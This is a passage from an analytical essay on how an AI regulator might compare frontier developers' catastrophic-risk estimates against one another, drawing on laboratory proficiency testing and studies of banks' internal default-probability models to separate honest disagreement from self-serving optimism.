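When results are scored against the consensus, the only accurate laboratory gets a warning and the others get perfect scores. Adding participants who use the same faulty method would only strengthen the consensus on 38. The choice of σ can also hide poor work. If the organiser calculates σ from the spread of the participants' results, a group of careless laboratories will produce a large σ, and nearly all of them will pass.

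For an AI regulator, a model with a planted ability is the closest equivalent to a sample with a weighed amount of lead. Even a few such models would be more useful than a large set of cases scored only against the peer median. The median could still help identify a developer whose testing or reasoning differs from the others'. But the regulator should call scores against the median a measure of agreement, and should not penalise a developer merely for being far from the median.

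Laboratories may also need good scores to keep their accreditation or customers, which gives them a reason to take extra care with test samples or check their answers with another laboratory. American rules for clinical laboratories therefore require staff to treat test samples like patients' samples, and forbid them to send the samples elsewhere or discuss results with other laboratories before the deadline. An AI regulator should likewise forbid developers to compare answers before submitting them.

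### How much disagreement to expect from AI developers

The ASSURANCE teams had decades of data on pipes and tanks, yet their estimates still typically differed by a factor of 44 after the organisers had fixed the main assumptions. AI developers have much less experience of the harms they are predicting, so a tenfold gap between two of them would not be surprising. The factor of 44 may not apply to AI, however, because the teams were estimating very rare accidents, whereas a determined and well-equipped group may have quite a high chance of succeeding in a specified attack. If all the developers put that chance between 1% and 50%, their answers can't differ by more than a factor of 50.

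The ASSURANCE figures are also a reason for caution when one developer's estimates are consistently low, though that pattern would seem more suspicious than a single large gap. In the first round, one team gave the highest estimate for nine of the 11 accidents, and another gave the lowest, or tied for it, on six. Neither team owned the plant. Their choice of data, the failures they considered and their general level of caution were enough to push their estimates mostly in one direction. An AI developer that gave the lowest estimate in nine of 11 cases would clearly be a lenient assessor, but it might have been just as lenient about a plant it had no stake in.

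## How is the spread between developers measured?

If one AI developer often gave the lowest answers, as one team did in the ammonia exercise, a regulator would want to know how far below its peers the developer usually was and whether chance could explain the gap. To find out, the regulator would have to separate the developer's usual level from the scatter in its individual answers.

### A model of one answer

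Suppose several developers each give a probability for several reference cases. Write pᵢⱼ for the probability that developer i gives for case j. A simple model of this answer is

log pᵢⱼ = cⱼ + dᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The *case effect*, cⱼ, is the general level of the answers to case j, which is higher for a case that everyone finds dangerous. The *developer effect*, dᵢ, is how far above or below that level developer i's answers tend to be across cases. A consistently optimistic developer would have a negative developer effect, but so would one with a defensible method that happens to give low figures. The *error*, eᵢⱼ, is whatever remains, such as the effect of a lucky test run or a misread condition. Errors go in both directions, so averaging over many cases tends to cancel them but not the developer effect.

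Logarithms turn ratios into differences. The base-10 logarithm of 1% is −2 and that of 0.1% is −3, so every tenfold fall subtracts one. This matters for small probabilities, where plain subtraction can make a twofold gap look bigger than a tenfold one. If the peer median is 1%, a developer that says 2% is one percentage point above it, and a developer that says 0.1% is only 0.9 points below it. On the logarithmic scale, the two deviations are +0.3 and −1. The percentage deviations that the Basel Committee used for banks have the same flaw as plain subtraction, because no answer can be more than 100% below the median. This mattered little for loans to companies, where most banks were fairly close together.

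Logarithms also suit small probabilities because assessors often calculate them by multiplying the chances of several steps. If an assessor doubles their estimate of the chance that attackers get into a network, the final probability also doubles, whatever the chances of the other steps, and its base-10 logarithm rises by about 0.3.

Zero has no logarithm, so the regulator must require developers to give a probability above zero. The logarithm of the probability also barely changes between 90% and 99%, although the chance that the attack fails drops from 10% to 1%. For high probabilities, the regulator should therefore use the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p), instead. For probabilities of a few percent or less, the two logarithms give almost the same results.

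Chemists use a similar model to compare laboratories. Thompson's *On matrix reference materials characterised by proficiency test* splits a result into the true value, a bias common to all laboratories, the laboratory's own bias and random variation. In the model for AI developers, the case effect combines the true value with any common bias, and comparing developers cannot separate the two.

### Five developers and three cases

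Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Developer | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Ratio to peer median | Log deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% | 2 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.005% | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| D | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.1 | −1.00 |
| **Peer median** | **1%** | **0.1%** | **0.01%** | | |

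From lowest to highest, the answers to case 1 are 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 2%, so the peer median is 1%. The medians for the other two cases are calculated the same way.

To compare rankings, a regulator can calculate the correlation between each developer's ranking of the cases and the ranking by peer medians, as the Basel Committee did for borrowers. With n cases and no ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

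All five developers rank the cases in the same order as the medians, with case 1 the most dangerous and case 3 the least. Every developer's rank correlation is therefore 1, including E's, even though E's estimates are a tenth of the median on every case. Banks also agreed more about ranks than about levels, though the pattern was less clear.

The invented answers contain no error, because each developer deviates by the same factor every time. Real answers would vary more. If E had said 0.05%, 0.02% and 0.001%, it would be 20-fold, fivefold and tenfold below the medians. Averaging the logarithms still gives tenfold, since 20 × 5 × 10 is 1,000 and its cube root is 10. The regulator would estimate E's developer effect at −1 and treat the remaining twofold deviations in the first two cases as error.

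### When each measure misleads

The *interquartile range* spans the middle half of the answers. For case 1 it runs from 0.5% to 1%, a factor of two. It is a reasonable guide to ordinary disagreement, but E could lower its answer to one in a billion without changing the range. The EBA therefore reports wider ranges as well. In its corporate figures, only the wider ranges narrowed after 2015, so the interquartile range alone would not have shown the change. The EBA's widest range leaves out about two of the 40 banks at each end, but a panel of five is too small to use a range like this.

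The *standard deviation of the logarithms* uses every answer. For case 1 it is 0.50, which corresponds to a factor of 3.1. Without E's answer it would be 0.25, a factor of 1.8. So a standard deviation of 0.50 may mean that everyone disagrees, or that four developers are close together and one is far away. The regulator has to look at the individual answers to find out which.

Another option is the *coefficient of variation*, the ordinary standard deviation divided by the mean. The EBA uses it to compare estimates of different sizes. For corporate loans at banks that estimate both PD and LGD, the coefficient was 40% for the PDs used for capital and 74% for those used in accounts. It works badly when answers differ by large factors, because the highest answers dominate. In case 1, for example, B contributes more to the coefficient than E does.

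A developer's own answer also affects the median against which the regulator judges it. Suppose five developers answer 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 3% and 3%. The median is 0.3%, so the developer that gave that answer has a deviation of zero. The *leave-one-out median* avoids this by using only the other developers' answers. For this developer it is 0.77%, halfway between 0.2% and 3% on the logarithmic scale, and the developer's answer is lower by a factor of 2.6. The drawback is that the leave-one-out median can be a value that nobody gave. In the main example, A and D come out 1.4 times above their peers despite giving the middle answer, while E is still tenfold below.

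Rank correlation depends heavily on which cases the regulator chooses. If the cases' risks are tenfold apart, a developer can make threefold errors and usually still rank them correctly. If they are 10% apart, tiny errors will put them in the wrong order. With three cases, a developer guessing at random would have a one in six chance of a perfect score. The Basel Committee's charts of rank correlations exclude banks that gave estimates for fewer than 10 borrowers of the relevant type.

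A regulator should report rank and level separately. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/180* (2017), which governs the yearly comparison of banks, requires supervisors to do this for borrowers that rarely default. They must check whether a bank differs from its peers because it ranks borrowers differently or because it assigns different probabilities of default to its grades. An AI developer that ranks cases unusually may have misunderstood some of them. A developer with normal rankings but low risk levels has probably understood the cases but applies a more lenient scale.

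### Five to eight developers are very few

With so few developers, a change in one developer's answer can move the median that all of them are compared with. If D changed its answer to case 1 from 1% to 0.1%, the median would fall to 0.5%. B would go from twofold to fourfold above the median, and E from tenfold to fivefold below it, though neither had changed its answer.

Chance also produces outliers, because one developer always has to be lowest. Suppose five developers have no developer effects, and their errors have a standard deviation equal to a factor of three. On average, the lowest answer to a case will be a factor of about 3.6 below the middle. Over three cases, there is a 52% chance that the same developer will be lowest at least twice and a 4% chance that it will be lowest all three times. E's place at the bottom of the table is therefore weak evidence on its own. The size and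 consistency of E's gap are better evidence.

The regulator might try to allow for chance by scoring each developer against the panel's standard deviation. Kuselman and Fajgelj (2010), in *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, advise against this for laboratory comparisons with fewer than 30 participants, because a small group's standard deviation is unstable. By their formula, a sample of five will usually have a standard deviation between 0.35 and 1.67 times the true value.

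A worse problem is that an extreme answer increases the standard deviation that the regulator uses to judge it. In a group of n, no answer can be more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean. For five developers the limit is 1.79, so no developer could reach the score of 2 that counts as a warning in laboratory comparisons, however extreme its answer. E would score −1.6, which is "satisfactory". A score of 3 is impossible with fewer than 11 participants.

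Kuselman and Fajgelj recommend taking the target standard deviation from outside the group. If an AI regulator decided in advance that a factor of two was an ordinary difference, the target would be 0.30. Measured from the median, B would then score +1, C −1 and E −3.3, so E would stand out. Kuselman and Fajgelj also recommend that small schemes use an independently established value instead of a mean or median wherever possible. For AI, this is another reason to use models with planted abilities, although these cannot provide the true probability of a catastrophe.

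### How many cases are enough?

More cases help because errors partly cancel. If a developer's error on one case has a standard deviation of σ on a log scale, the error in its average over n independent cases has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If the developer is typically off by a factor of three on each case, its average over nine cases would typically be off by a factor of about 1.4.

Suppose the regulator wants to detect a developer whose answers are threefold below its peers', a developer effect of log 3 = 0.48 in size. It accepts a 5% chance of flagging a developer that has no such effect, and wants an 80% chance of catching one that does. The number of cases it needs is roughly

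n = 1.3 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / 0.48)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 1.3 allows for error in the median of the other four developers' judgments. If the typical error is also a factor of three, σ is 0.48, the last term is 1, and the regulator needs 11 cases.

That is enough for one developer that the regulator picked in advance. If the regulator checks all five developers, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to roughly one in five. To keep that chance near 5%, the regulator can accept only a 1% chance of a false alarm for each developer, which means using 2.58 instead of 1.96.

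| Typical error on one case | Cases needed for one chosen developer | Cases needed to check all five |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Factor of 3 | 11 | 16 |
| Factor of 5 | 22 | 33 |
| Factor of 10 | 45 | 67 |

Nobody knows which row applies to AI developers, but the ammonia exercise offers a rough guide. The highest of the six teams' estimates was 44 times the lowest, which implies a standard deviation of about a factor of 4.5 if the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve. Some of that spread came from the teams' consistent habits, so the error alone was probably smaller. A regulator might therefore plan for 20 or 30 cases.

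The regulator could not get all 22 cases by asking for full tests. Under the specimen conditions for a cyber case, four testers work for 20 days, so 22 such cases would take each developer 1,760 working days, or about eight years of one person's time. Most of the cases would have to be fixed files of results, or the regulator would have to add up the answers over several years, during which a developer's methods could change.

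The cases also have to be reasonably independent. If a developer wrongly assumes that defenders notice every attack within an hour, its answers to 20 cyber cases will all be too low for the same reason. The calculation would then treat one mistaken assumption as a general tendency to judge risk low.

Evidence from banks suggests that developer effects could be small compared with errors. *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017) used German data on 40 banks and 17,000 corporate borrowers from 2008 to 2012. Differences between the banks' general levels explained 5% of the variation in default probabilities for the same borrowers, and the other 95% was idiosyncratic. At that ratio, a regulator would need about 150 shared cases to detect a developer effect of typical size, even if it knew the peers' level exactly.

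By contrast, Stepankova (2020) found in *Consistency of Banks' Internal Probability of Default Estimates* that a considerable part of the variance was systematic, especially in models of investment funds. The spread also shrank when more information about the borrower was available. The 5% figure is therefore not a general rule, and errors may well be larger on AI cases with little evidence. A developer could also be lenient about cyberattacks and strict about biology. The regulator could estimate a separate developer effect for each risk, but would need enough cases of each.

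Even a small bank effect matters for capital, because a bank's errors on individual loans tend to cancel over thousands of loans, while a general leaning toward high or low estimates does not. Berg and Koziol calculated that using average risk weights would change the capital ratios of the ten largest banks by up to about one percentage point. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, so its errors have much less chance to cancel. A developer with no general leaning could still badly underestimate the risk of the one model that matters, which is a reason to examine large single deviations as well as averages.

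### When the judgment is a word

Developers mostly publish categories, so a regulator may have to work with answers such as "high" and "low". Suppose the five developers in the example report "high" for 1% or more, "moderate" from 0.1% up to 1%, and "low" for anything less:

| Developer | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | High | Moderate | Low |
| C | Moderate | Low | Low |
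| E | Moderate | Low | Low |

C and E now look identical, although C's answers are half the median and E's are a tenth of it. B's higher answers now fall in the same category as most of the others, and case 3 is uninformative. The regulator can still find the median category and count how often each developer falls below it, but can't calculate a ratio or a standard deviation without inventing numbers for the words.

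This example assumes that all developers use the same cut-offs. If they choose their own, a developer that rates a risk "moderate" may think the risk is low, or may reserve "high" for something worse. Banks have a related problem. Many assign each borrower a grade, then look up the probability of default (PD) for that grade on a *master scale*. The Basel Committee found that these scales differed, so two banks could give a borrower the same grade and still use different PDs.

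The regulator's best option is to ask developers for a probability as well as a category. If they refuse, it can at least define the categories in numbers and choose cases near the boundaries. It could also prepare, say, ten files about the same kind of attack, each with slightly more alarming test results than the last, and ask which ones meet a defined threshold. If developer A says yes from the fourth file upwards and developer E only from the seventh, E requires more evidence before it declares a danger. This comparison doesn't require anyone to state a probability, but it can't show how large a difference in risk the three steps represent.

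### When the answers are too close together

Under the European Commission's rules, bank supervisors must investigate an unusually low standard deviation as well as an unusually high one. If independent assessors typically differ by a factor of three, five answers will have a standard deviation below a factor of 1.5 only about once in 32 cases. If this happens repeatedly, the regulator should ask how independent the answers were.

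The developers may have agreed because they had good evidence. Thompson argues that a clear consensus among laboratories is a sign that the value is right, provided that they have validated their methods and that different methods lead to the same result. Agreement on about 1% would therefore be reassuring if the developers had used different tests and reasoning. But if they all relied on the same benchmark or the same contractor's report, their five answers would provide little more evidence than one, as with the three ammonia teams that started from nearly identical failure rates. Developers might also have guessed where the median would be and aimed for it.

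Agreement can also become less informative over time. Thompson observes that laboratories tend to drop other methods in favour of the one they consider best. This usually reduces bias, but once only one method is left, nobody can test for any remaining bias. A regulator that wants developers to adopt common tests should therefore still require them to use different tests on some cases.

The regulator can even create the agreement itself. Thompson writes that organisers certifying a reference material may send discrepant results back to the laboratories. They then include a revised result in the new consensus if it is closer to the old one, and ignore it if it is further away. Anthropic's survey had a similar weakness, because the company went back only to the staff whose answers were higher. A regulator that lets developers revise their answers should ask all of them to check their work,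 including those nearest the median.

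## How can honest disagreement be told from self-serving optimism?

A developer that judges its risks to be far lower than its peers do may still be right. The Basel Committee gave the same warning about the outlying banks in its 2013 exercise. *Some Evidence on the Consistency of Banks' Internal Credit Ratings* compares the ratings that more than two dozen banks gave their borrowers between 1994 and 1998. It also says that some inconsistency is to be expected, because "reasonable people may differ" about a borrower, but that bias or very frequent inconsistency may be a reason to review how a bank assigns its ratings.

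A regulator has to look for patterns that self-interest would produce and honest disagreement usually would not. A developer might judge risk to be low when it needs that result, or judge its own models more leniently than its rivals'. Every such pattern can also have an innocent cause.

### Low estimates from banks that need them

If self-interest lowers a bank's risk estimates, the estimates should be lowest where the bank gains most from low ones. A bank gains more from a low estimate when it has little capital to spare. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested whether banks with little spare capital gave lower probabilities of default than other banks did for the same borrowers.

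Plosser and Santos used an American supervisory database of syndicated loans of at least $20 million. Each quarter between 2010 and 2013, 15 very large banks reported their own estimates of the probability of default (PD) for the loans in which they had a share. The sample covered 14,870 loans to 7,569 borrowers. For each loan and quarter, Plosser and Santos subtracted the median PD from each bank's PD. For a typical loan, only two of the 15 banks reported a PD, so the median was halfway between their estimates and each bank's deviation was half the difference.

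One bank's probabilities of default (PDs) were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it. Plosser and Santos tested whether capital helped explain these differences, using the Tier 1 ratio, which counts only core capital. A bank whose ratio was one percentage point lower had PDs about 0.07 percentage points lower, a sizeable effect given that the typical loan had a PD of 0.7%. Weighted by the amounts lent, the PDs of low-capital and high-capital banks differed by as much as one percentage point. They calculated that cutting an average loan's PD from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers its risk weight from 90% to 75%.

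This correlation could have causes other than self-interest. Plosser and Santos dismiss three of them fairly easily. Low PDs raise the Tier 1 ratio by reducing risk-weighted assets, so a bank with honestly low PDs should appear to have more capital, not less. A bank that had just suffered losses would have less capital, but it should have responded by raising its PDs. And a bank with poor modellers should make errors in both directions.

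It is harder to rule out that some banks are simply bolder, sincerely seeing less risk and therefore choosing to hold less capital. Plosser and Santos addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time. When a bank's capital ratio fell, its estimated probabilities of default also tended to fall relative to its peers', which a fixed temperament cannot explain.

Low-capital banks might also be pickier, joining only loans they considered safer than other banks did. Plosser and Santos therefore looked separately at new loans that a bank had arranged itself. An arranger has less freedom to stay out of a loan because it earns fees, has a relationship with the borrower and normally keeps a share. Among these loans, the link between capital and PD was nearly twice as strong as in the full sample.

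The link was also stronger for risky borrowers, for loans that were large relative to the bank's other loans, and for private companies. A low PD on a large loan saves the bank more capital, and a low PD for a private company is harder to dispute because less public information is available.

Plosser and Santos also compared banks' estimates of the probability of default (PD) with the interest rates on the loans. A bank that really believes a borrower is safe should be willing to lend to it at a low rate. For a given PD, however, low-capital banks charged more than high-capital banks. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it partly follows from the low PDs themselves. If competition forces every bank to charge a borrower about the same rate, the bank with the lowest PD will always seem to charge a lot for the risk.

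The more informative result is that low-capital banks' PDs explained less of the variation in their interest rates. Those banks apparently set prices using information they had left out of their reported PDs. But only eight banks had enough loans for this test, and the result was statistically modest. A bank that was honestly optimistic and bad at modelling would also report low PDs that were weakly linked to its prices.

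The comparison of each bank with itself is therefore the best evidence in the study, though it still measures banks against their peers rather than against actual defaults. Plosser and Santos (2018) reported the same main patterns in a later version, *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, and concluded that the results suggest banks underreport risk in response to capital constraints.

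### Why a similar study found less

Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied the same kind of loan and reached a milder conclusion. They used a May 2011 survey in which the Federal Reserve asked nine large American banks for their estimates. At least two banks provided estimates for each of 659 loans.

For probability of default (PD), only three banks differed from the median bank by more than chance would easily explain. Two were lower, by 0.62 and 0.33 percentage points, and one was higher, by 0.45. For loss given default (LGD), seven banks differed by more than chance would easily explain. The lowest was about 13 percentage points below the median bank and the highest about 17 above it. The highest would therefore need roughly twice as much capital as the lowest for identical loans.

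The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Firestone and Rezende found gaps in probability of default (PD) about as large as those in Plosser and Santos, but they had 1,795 estimates, compared with more than 150,000 in the later study, so chance was harder to rule out. About 96% of their loans were to public companies, for which Plosser and Santos found a weaker link between the gaps and capital. None of their nine banks yet had permission to use its estimates to set its capital requirement, which would have weakened the incentive to underestimate risk. The same was true of some banks in Plosser and Santos's sample.

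Firestone and Rezende also give legitimate reasons for banks to disagree about LGD. A bank that classifies troubled loans as defaults early will record more defaults that end without a loss, which lowers its average LGD. Leaving out loans under $50,000, which typically have high loss rates, also lowers the average. Some banks are also better than others at recovering money. Two banks could therefore report different LGDs for the same loan and both be right.

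One study tried to find out whether banks believed their own estimates of loss given default (LGD) by looking at how much of each loan a bank held. Each additional percentage point of LGD was associated with a share about 2.6 percentage points smaller. Banks may have bought more of the loans they sincerely considered safer, bought more of the loans that needed little capital, or lowered their LGDs on the loans where they had the most at stake. Nine banks were too few to test these motives properly.

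Banks disagreed more systematically about loss given default (LGD) than about probability of default (PD). Yet Plosser and Santos found a link between PD estimates and a bank's capital, which affects its incentive to understate risk, and found no such link for LGD. They suggest that banks have more freedom in choosing data for a PD model, and that a fall in PD from 1.5% to 0.5% attracts less notice than the equivalent fall in LGD, from 36% to 12%. An AI regulator that investigated only the widest gaps between developers' risk estimates could similarly miss the gaps caused by self-interest.

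In Berg and Koziol's German study, the general level of each bank's estimates explained only 5% of the variation. The American data are consistent with this, since the bank and the quarter together explained 5% of the deviations when measured in percentage points, or 14% when measured as a percentage of the median. A motive that lowered all of a bank's estimates equally could therefore explain only a little of the disagreement about any one loan.

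### Which way the unexplained deviations lean

Developers making honest mistakes should overestimate risk about as often as they underestimate it. A regulator can't test this by counting answers above and below the peer median, because about half will always be on each side. It first has to decide which deviations from the median have a good explanation.

European supervisors judge every year whether banks' risk estimates are justified. In the 2025 exercise, according to the EBA, they considered almost half of the estimates adequate on average. In several portfolios, they judged about 10% to 13% of estimates to be low without justification, but they rarely judged more than 5% to be high without justification. So in those portfolios, unjustified estimates were at least twice as likely to be low as high.

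Self-interest would produce this imbalance, but so could the way supervisors sort the estimates. A bank can justify a high estimate as a margin of conservatism, and supervisors have reason to examine low estimates more closely because they are required to correct only underestimates. Supervisors might therefore label more of the low estimates unjustified even if banks erred equally in both directions.

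An AI regulator could reduce this problem by having reviewers judge a developer's choices before they learn how those choices affected the result. This would work for a decision such as which failed test runs to exclude, but not for an assumption that defenders notice every attack within an hour, because reviewers can tell without seeing the result that this assumption lowers the estimated risk.

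A regulator can also look for inconsistency within one company. The EBA does this for banks by comparing their accounting and regulatory estimates of the probability of default (PD). Both estimates describe the same bank's loans, so differences between banks' customers cannot explain a gap between them. For corporate loans, the accounting PD was below 38% of the regulatory PD at a tenth of the banks and above 175% at another tenth. A bank in the second group is much more pessimistic in its accounts than in its capital calculation, though accounting PDs also respond faster to the economy, which could explain part of the gap.

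The typical bank was more pessimistic in its capital calculation, the opposite of what we would expect if it were trying to save capital. But the rules explain much of this pessimism. For loss given default (LGD), the median ratio was 81% for corporate loans and only 50% for mortgages, partly because regulatory LGDs assume a bad economy and those for mortgages had a minimum of 10%.

A bank also has an incentive to keep both estimates low. A low accounting PD reduces the money the bank sets aside for bad loans, which raises its reported profit. Even if the two estimates agreed, both could be too low.

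The regulator might compare the risk judgment in an AI developer's official report with the one the developer gave an insurer, or with the assumptions its security team used to set a budget. Warnings to investors would be less useful, because lawyers often want them to mention every conceivable danger.

A bank's PDs can also be checked against its own default history. If a bank has had many defaults, low PDs look odd even without comparing them to its peers' estimates. The EBA found that average PDs were above ten-year average default rates in every asset class, so a bank can report lower PDs than its peers and still be above its own default rate. Less reassuringly, among corporate lenders, the quarter with the lowest default rates reported much the same PDs as the next quarter, which had more defaults.

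Slow updating can look like optimism in this test. For most retail loans, default rates had been rising since 2022, and in some cases estimated probabilities of default (PDs) had risen less. A PD is supposed to reflect a long-run average, so it will lag behind a recent rise even if nobody wants it to be low. A PD may also be low because the bank has stopped making the kind of loan that caused its past defaults.

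### Changing one assumption at a time

These patterns can suggest that something is wrong with a developer's judgments, but not where. To find the source, the regulator can replace one company's assumptions with another's, as the Basel Committee did when it gave every bank the median PD or the median LGD. In this invented cyber case, two developers each multiply three probabilities:

| Step in the attack | Developer A | Developer B |
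|---|---|---|
| Attackers get into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Once inside, they reach the control systems | 30% | 40% |
| They cause a blackout before defenders stop them | 10% | 50% |
| **Chance that the attack succeeds** | **0.6%** | **6%** |

If A uses B's figure for the last step, A's estimate rises from 0.6% to 3%, leaving a twofold gap between them. The tenfold disagreement is therefore mostly about defenders, so the regulator can ask both developers for their evidence on that point.

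When an estimate is a simple product, replacing one factor changes it by the same ratio whatever the other factors are. But the effects on the spread of estimates can't simply be added together. In the Committee's results for loans to governments, the reductions from equalising probability of default (PD) and from equalising loss given default (LGD) add up to 132 percentage points, although the standard deviation was only 110% before either change. A regulator can use such figures to tell which assumption matters more, but shouldn't treat them as shares of the disagreement.

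After finding the assumption, the regulator needs to know when the developer made it. If A wrote down the 10% before testing began, the test results can't have influenced it. But perhaps A started with 40%, which would have made its overall answer 2.4%, and changed the figure after noticing that its policy required stronger safeguards above 1%. Dated drafts would show whether this happened. Better still, developers could file their assumptions with the regulator before they run any tests.

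A late change may still be correct. People often find real mistakes because a result surprised them, and they should be allowed to fix them. The regulator should therefore also check whether the developer re-examined the results that did not cause a problem. Suppose a developer rechecks ten draft results above a threshold and lowers four that contain errors, but never rechecks the ten below it. All four corrections are right, but the final results lean towards low risk because any errors in the other ten remain. Anthropic's selective follow-up to its staff survey had this weakness.

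An assumption can be biased even if it was chosen early. An experienced team knows which methods tend to give low risk estimates and can choose one in advance. Data that leave out a financial crisis, as two banks' data did in the 2013 exercise, can make a model underestimate risk no matter when the bank chose them.

At the banks the Basel Committee visited, discretion pushed risk estimates both up and down, so discretion alone is not grounds for suspicion. But Plosser and Santos found the link between capital and risk estimates mainly where banks had discretion and stood to gain from a low estimate. A regulator should therefore look most closely at assumptions that are hard to check and that determine whether a developer crosses a threshold.

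### Judging one's own model

A developer can have perfectly ordinary estimates on average and still favour itself. In this example, two developers each assess both of their models under the same conditions:

| | A's model | B's model | Typical answer (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer A's judgment** | 0.1% | 1% | 0.32% |
| **Developer B's judgment** | 1% | 0.1% | 0.32% |

Each developer rates its own model as ten times safer than the other's. Their average ratings are identical, so comparing only the averages would show no difference between the developers.

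To detect this, the regulator can add a term for self-favouring to its basic model of an answer. Let s be the amount by which the logarithm of a developer's answer changes when it made the model itself. Write p(A, B) for A's judgment of B's model. Then the average self-favouring of the two developers is

s = ½ × [log p(A, A) + log p(B, B) − log p(A, B) − log p(B, A)]

Each model and each developer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the models' real danger and the developers' general strictness cancel out. In the example, s = ½ × (−3 − 3 + 2 + 2) = −1, or a factor of ten in each developer's own favour.

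That is only an average, because each developer's contribution cannot be worked out from four numbers. The same table could arise if B judged every model, including its own, ten times more leniently than A, and A's model really were ten times as dangerous as B's. Then B would not be favouring itself at all, and A would be favouring itself a hundredfold.

Having both companies assess a reference model that neither made would settle the matter. If A and B gave it the same probability, they would be equally strict in general, and each would be favouring itself tenfold. If B's probability was a tenth of A's, the second explanation would fit. When three or more developers assess each other, their judgments of third parties' models can serve the same purpose.

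Errors in the developers' estimates limit what a regulator can learn from one round of assessments. If five developers assess all five current models and each estimate is typically off by a factor of three, the regulator could estimate how much they favour their own models on average to within a factor of about three either way. For a single developer, the margin would be about a factor of 15, so even an apparent tenfold bias could be due to chance. The regulator would need to repeat the exercise over several risks or several years before accusing any developer.

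The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic did not produce the risk judgments that this test needs. Evidence from banking is indirect. Plosser and Santos found that, after allowing for each bank's general level, a bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default was about 0.06 percentage points lower, relative to other lenders' estimates, when it had arranged the loan. Firestone and Rezende found that banks' estimates of loss given default were about 1.7 percentage points lower for borrowers for whom they had led a syndicate. These banks may have been lenient towards their own deals, but they may also have known the borrowers better. The "home bias" that the Basel Committee found is ambiguous in the same way.

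*The limits of model-based regulation* comes closer to separating honest disagreement from self-serving optimism. As Plosser and Santos describe it, the study used German companies with at least two loans from the same bank, where the bank's internal model set the capital requirement for one loan and standard weights set it for another. The bank knew just as much about the company for both loans, so its knowledge of the borrower is a poor explanation for why loans under internal models had lower estimated probabilities of default but defaulted more often.

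A developer may know something reassuring about its own model. For example, it may have found that the model's success on a hacking test depended on a flaw in the test. The regulator can check by giving the developer's private evidence to its rivals, under suitable protection, and asking them to estimate the risk again. If their estimates fall from 1% to 0.2%, the evidence accounts for most of the tenfold gap. If they stay near 1%, either the developer is interpreting its evidence too favorably or its rivals don't trust the evidence.

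A developer's private knowledge should sometimes be alarming, since the developer has seen failures that outsiders have not. If a developer always rated its own systems as less risky than outsiders did, the gap would therefore be hard to explain by private knowledge.

The gap between the judgments might instead come from the rivals, who have an interest in making a competitor's model look dangerous. If each developer judged its own model correctly but exaggerated the other's risk tenfold, the table would look the same. A neutral assessor of both models, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, could help show whether the makers' or the rivals' judgments were inaccurate.

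The regulator could also ask two groups of the developer's staff to judge the same two files of test results, one from the developer's model and one from a rival's. The first group would see the files without the models' names, and the second would see them with the names. If only the second group favoured the company's own model, private knowledge of the results could not be the reason, because both groups saw the same results. The comparison would fail if the first group recognised their own model from its output, which they might well do, or if the name reminded the second group of other facts about the model.

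### What could stand in for bank capital?

Plosser and Santos could measure each bank's incentive with a single number, updated every quarter. AI developers have no equivalent, but a regulator could try several substitutes:

| Possible measure of incentive | Pattern that would look self-serving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A planned release | Lower answers in the weeks before a launch | Staff are busier then and may simply test less |
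| A rival's launch | Lower answers soon after a competitor releases a similar model | An uneventful launch is real evidence that such models are fairly safe |
| Closeness to a capability threshold | Many judgments just below the threshold and few just above | This requires numerical answers and many cases |
| A funding round or share sale | Lower answers while investors are deciding | Investors may be attracted by a model that sounds dangerously capable |
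| Dependence on one product | Lower answers from companies that rely on a single model for revenue | These companies may differ from the others in many other ways |

A planned release seems the most natural choice, but it has a problem that bank capital does not. A low estimated probability of default (PD) raises a bank's capital ratio, which would produce the opposite of the pattern Plosser and Santos found, in which banks with less capital reported lower PDs. A developer's low risk judgment makes a release more likely, so low judgments would tend to come just before releases even if every developer were completely honest. The regulator would therefore have to use a release date that the company had set before it assessed the model.

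A comparison could also avoid the problem by using shared reference cases, since judging someone else's old model safe does not cause a company to release its own new one. But then the company has little reason to bias its answer. A compromise would be to ask the developer to judge a file of test results that closely resemble those of its model awaiting release. A developer that called the file dangerous would find it awkward to call its own model safe a month later. The developer could judge a slightly altered version of the file when it had no release pending, and the two answers could be compared.

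A rival's launch has the advantage that the developer does not control its timing. The regulator could check whether the developer's answers changed more after the launch than those of developers that do not compete in that market. But there are so few frontier developers that none might be suitable for comparison.

All these measures would also lack data. The American study had 188 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter. Five developers, each with four major releases a year, would take more than nine years to produce that many, and their methods and models would change greatly in that time. At first, a regulator would probably learn more from dated records of how each developer reached its answer, because a single case can show that someone changed an assumption after seeing an unwelcome result.

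## Why does comparison miss optimism that all developers share?

Comparing developers' risk judgments, or one developer's judgments at different times, can reveal only differences between them. If every developer underestimates risk by a similar amount, the comparison cannot detect this *shared optimism*, no matter how large it is or how many cases the developers assess.

### Dividing every judgment by ten

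Take case 1 from the earlier example with five developers, and suppose that some common influence had made every judgment ten times lower:

| Developer | Original judgment | Ratio to peer median | Judgment divided by ten | Ratio to new peer median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| B | 2% | 2 | 0.2% | 2 |
| C | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.5 |
| D | 1% | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| E | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
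| **Peer median** | **1%** | | **0.1%** | |

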